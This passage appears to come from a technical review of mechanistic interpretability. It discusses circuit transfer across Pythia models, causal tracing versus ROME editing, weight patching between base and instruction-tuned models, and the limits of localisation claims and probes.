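In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections when they came from prompts of the same frequency, and 36.6 per cent when they came from prompts of different frequencies. Most of the variation between circuits was therefore unrelated to word frequency. Each circuit also worked almost as well on the other sets of prompts as on its own set. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the average difference in accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points.

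The researchers then looked for a core of connections shared across the five conditions. Connections that appeared under at least three conditions, though not necessarily all five, were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the models above 70 million parameters. The connections found under all five conditions recovered much less on their own, from 71 per cent in the smallest model down to 14 per cent in the largest.

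When the main tests were repeated on subject–verb agreement with another 75 circuits, the circuits again transferred well, and a majority core recovered nearly all the accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also use an intervention to support the claim that the computation is the same for rare and common words. They swapped the residual-stream vector at the last position between prompts with words of different frequencies, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped vector at least 94 per cent of the time. But these figures come from the best layer in each model, which was always a late one, such as layer 21 of 24. The transfer of whole circuits is better evidence, because by a late layer the vector may already contain the answer, and swapping it would transfer that answer however the model had found it.

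Transfer would mean little if the test could not detect different mechanisms, so a positive control used ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

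The same extraction procedure separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 per cent of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish the use of context from the use of stored knowledge, at least in small models that researchers selected because the two routes were separate. The routes may be more mixed in a pretrained model.

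The results leave three possible sources for the differences among the 75 circuits:

- The extraction procedure is unstable and returns different connections when repeated.
- Several small circuits can each reproduce the behaviour.
- The model contains several independent routes that it could use.

Bayat Makou and colleagues find direct support for the first two explanations. They consider the third consistent with their results but unproven, and testing it would require ablating several circuits together. The view that no single location exists is correct only if the third explanation is true, since an unstable search could return many circuits from a model with one mechanism.

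### Where an effect appears and where its cause is stored

Even a component that always matters may not hold the information the experimenter is looking for. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions that asked it to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The lead depended partly on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular country or city.

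The place where activations carry a fact can also differ from the place where changing the weights will alter it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit stored facts. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in a chosen MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

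They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it in each of nine layers to insert a false answer. They scored every edit by

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect in a layer should have higher rewrite scores there. In layer 6, which the method usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8 per cent.

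One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing effects never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variance. They explained the most when the edit used the same noisy version of the subject as tracing.

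Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In toy model 1, for example, the layer-2 head does all the copying, but changing an MLP in layer 10 to add 20 logits to "Rome" would make the model answer "Rome", even though layer 10 has no part in copying. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence about where the model originally stored or computed something. Hase and colleagues conclude only that researchers answer different questions with causal tracing and with editing, not that causal tracing is wrong.

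*Weight Patching* addresses the question of storage more directly by intervening on parameters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. They kept the prompt fixed, copied one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, and measured

score of *c* = (*F*(base model with *c*'s new weights) − *F*(base model)) / (*F*(trained model) − *F*(base model))

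Here *F* measures how closely the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position matches a direction that represents the instruction. This direction is the average difference between the trained model's activations with and without the instruction. A score of 1 would mean that one component's weights restored the whole signal.

For comparison, they copied activations instead of weights between the same two models. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer in capital letters, the largest effects came from attention heads in the middle layers when copying activations, and from MLP neurons in early layers when copying weights. The components with the largest effects overlapped little between the two methods.

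Further interventions supported different roles for the two groups. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that ability. Ablating the early neurons also greatly reduced it, and restoring them recovered much more. The heads attended strongly to the instruction's tokens, so Sun and colleagues infer that the heads collect and pass on a signal that the early neurons help to create.

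Activation patching on one of these heads would correctly show a large effect, but most of the changes training made to produce the behaviour would be elsewhere in the model. The same could be true of a head that brings "London" to the last position, if earlier components had to mark "London" as a capital before the head could attend to it.

Weight patching cannot detect a component whose weights are identical in the two models. Copying those weights changes nothing, so the component scores zero however much both models depend on it. For example, the method would miss a copying head that the trained model inherited unchanged from the base model. Sun and colleagues therefore describe their "source" as relative to the pair of models.

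### Locations that need not be unique

A shared core still counts as a location. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core included all 25 heads that showed the attention pattern of induction heads and most of the heads that supply the record of previous tokens. It is reasonable to say that the model copies from its context in these heads, even if several sets of connections among them would work.

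The list of components was also more stable than the list of connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. They consider this score inflated because it restores connections that the circuit had left out. The result is still useful to someone who only wants to know which components take part.

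Not every set of circuits will have such a core. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to extract a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test transfer for each task and method.

A less precise claim can also hold when a precise one fails. If the two sufficient heads are in layers 14 and 16, neither is the only location, but the city's name still arrives within a narrow band of layers. Suppose the heads are in layers 5 and 20. Restoring the last position's vector in the "Rome" run then brings back "London" from layer 5 onwards. Corrupting that vector in the "London" run removes "London" only from layer 20 onwards, because until then the second head can still copy in the name. The distance between the layers where these two effects begin measures the width of the band.

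Broad claims about location, however, may not distinguish one task from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped heavily because they contained largely the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent across its examples. A claim such as "the model uses its middle MLPs" may therefore be stable only because it is true of almost everything the model does.

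Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. How far this holds depends on the kind of control. An experimenter needs only one route to make a model give a particular answer, which is why ROME works in so many layers and why Minder and colleagues could switch between context and stored knowledge with one direction. But stopping a model from using some text requires blocking every route.

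Monitoring is an intermediate case. A monitor can read the city's name from either head if both always carry it, but if some prompts use only one head, a monitor on the other will miss those prompts. The residual stream at the last position is safer to monitor because whatever the heads bring there has to enter it, but a monitor that reads it late gives little warning before the answer.

Even an accurate monitor would not be evidence that the model does the computation where the monitor reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared film-review probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two at any layer.
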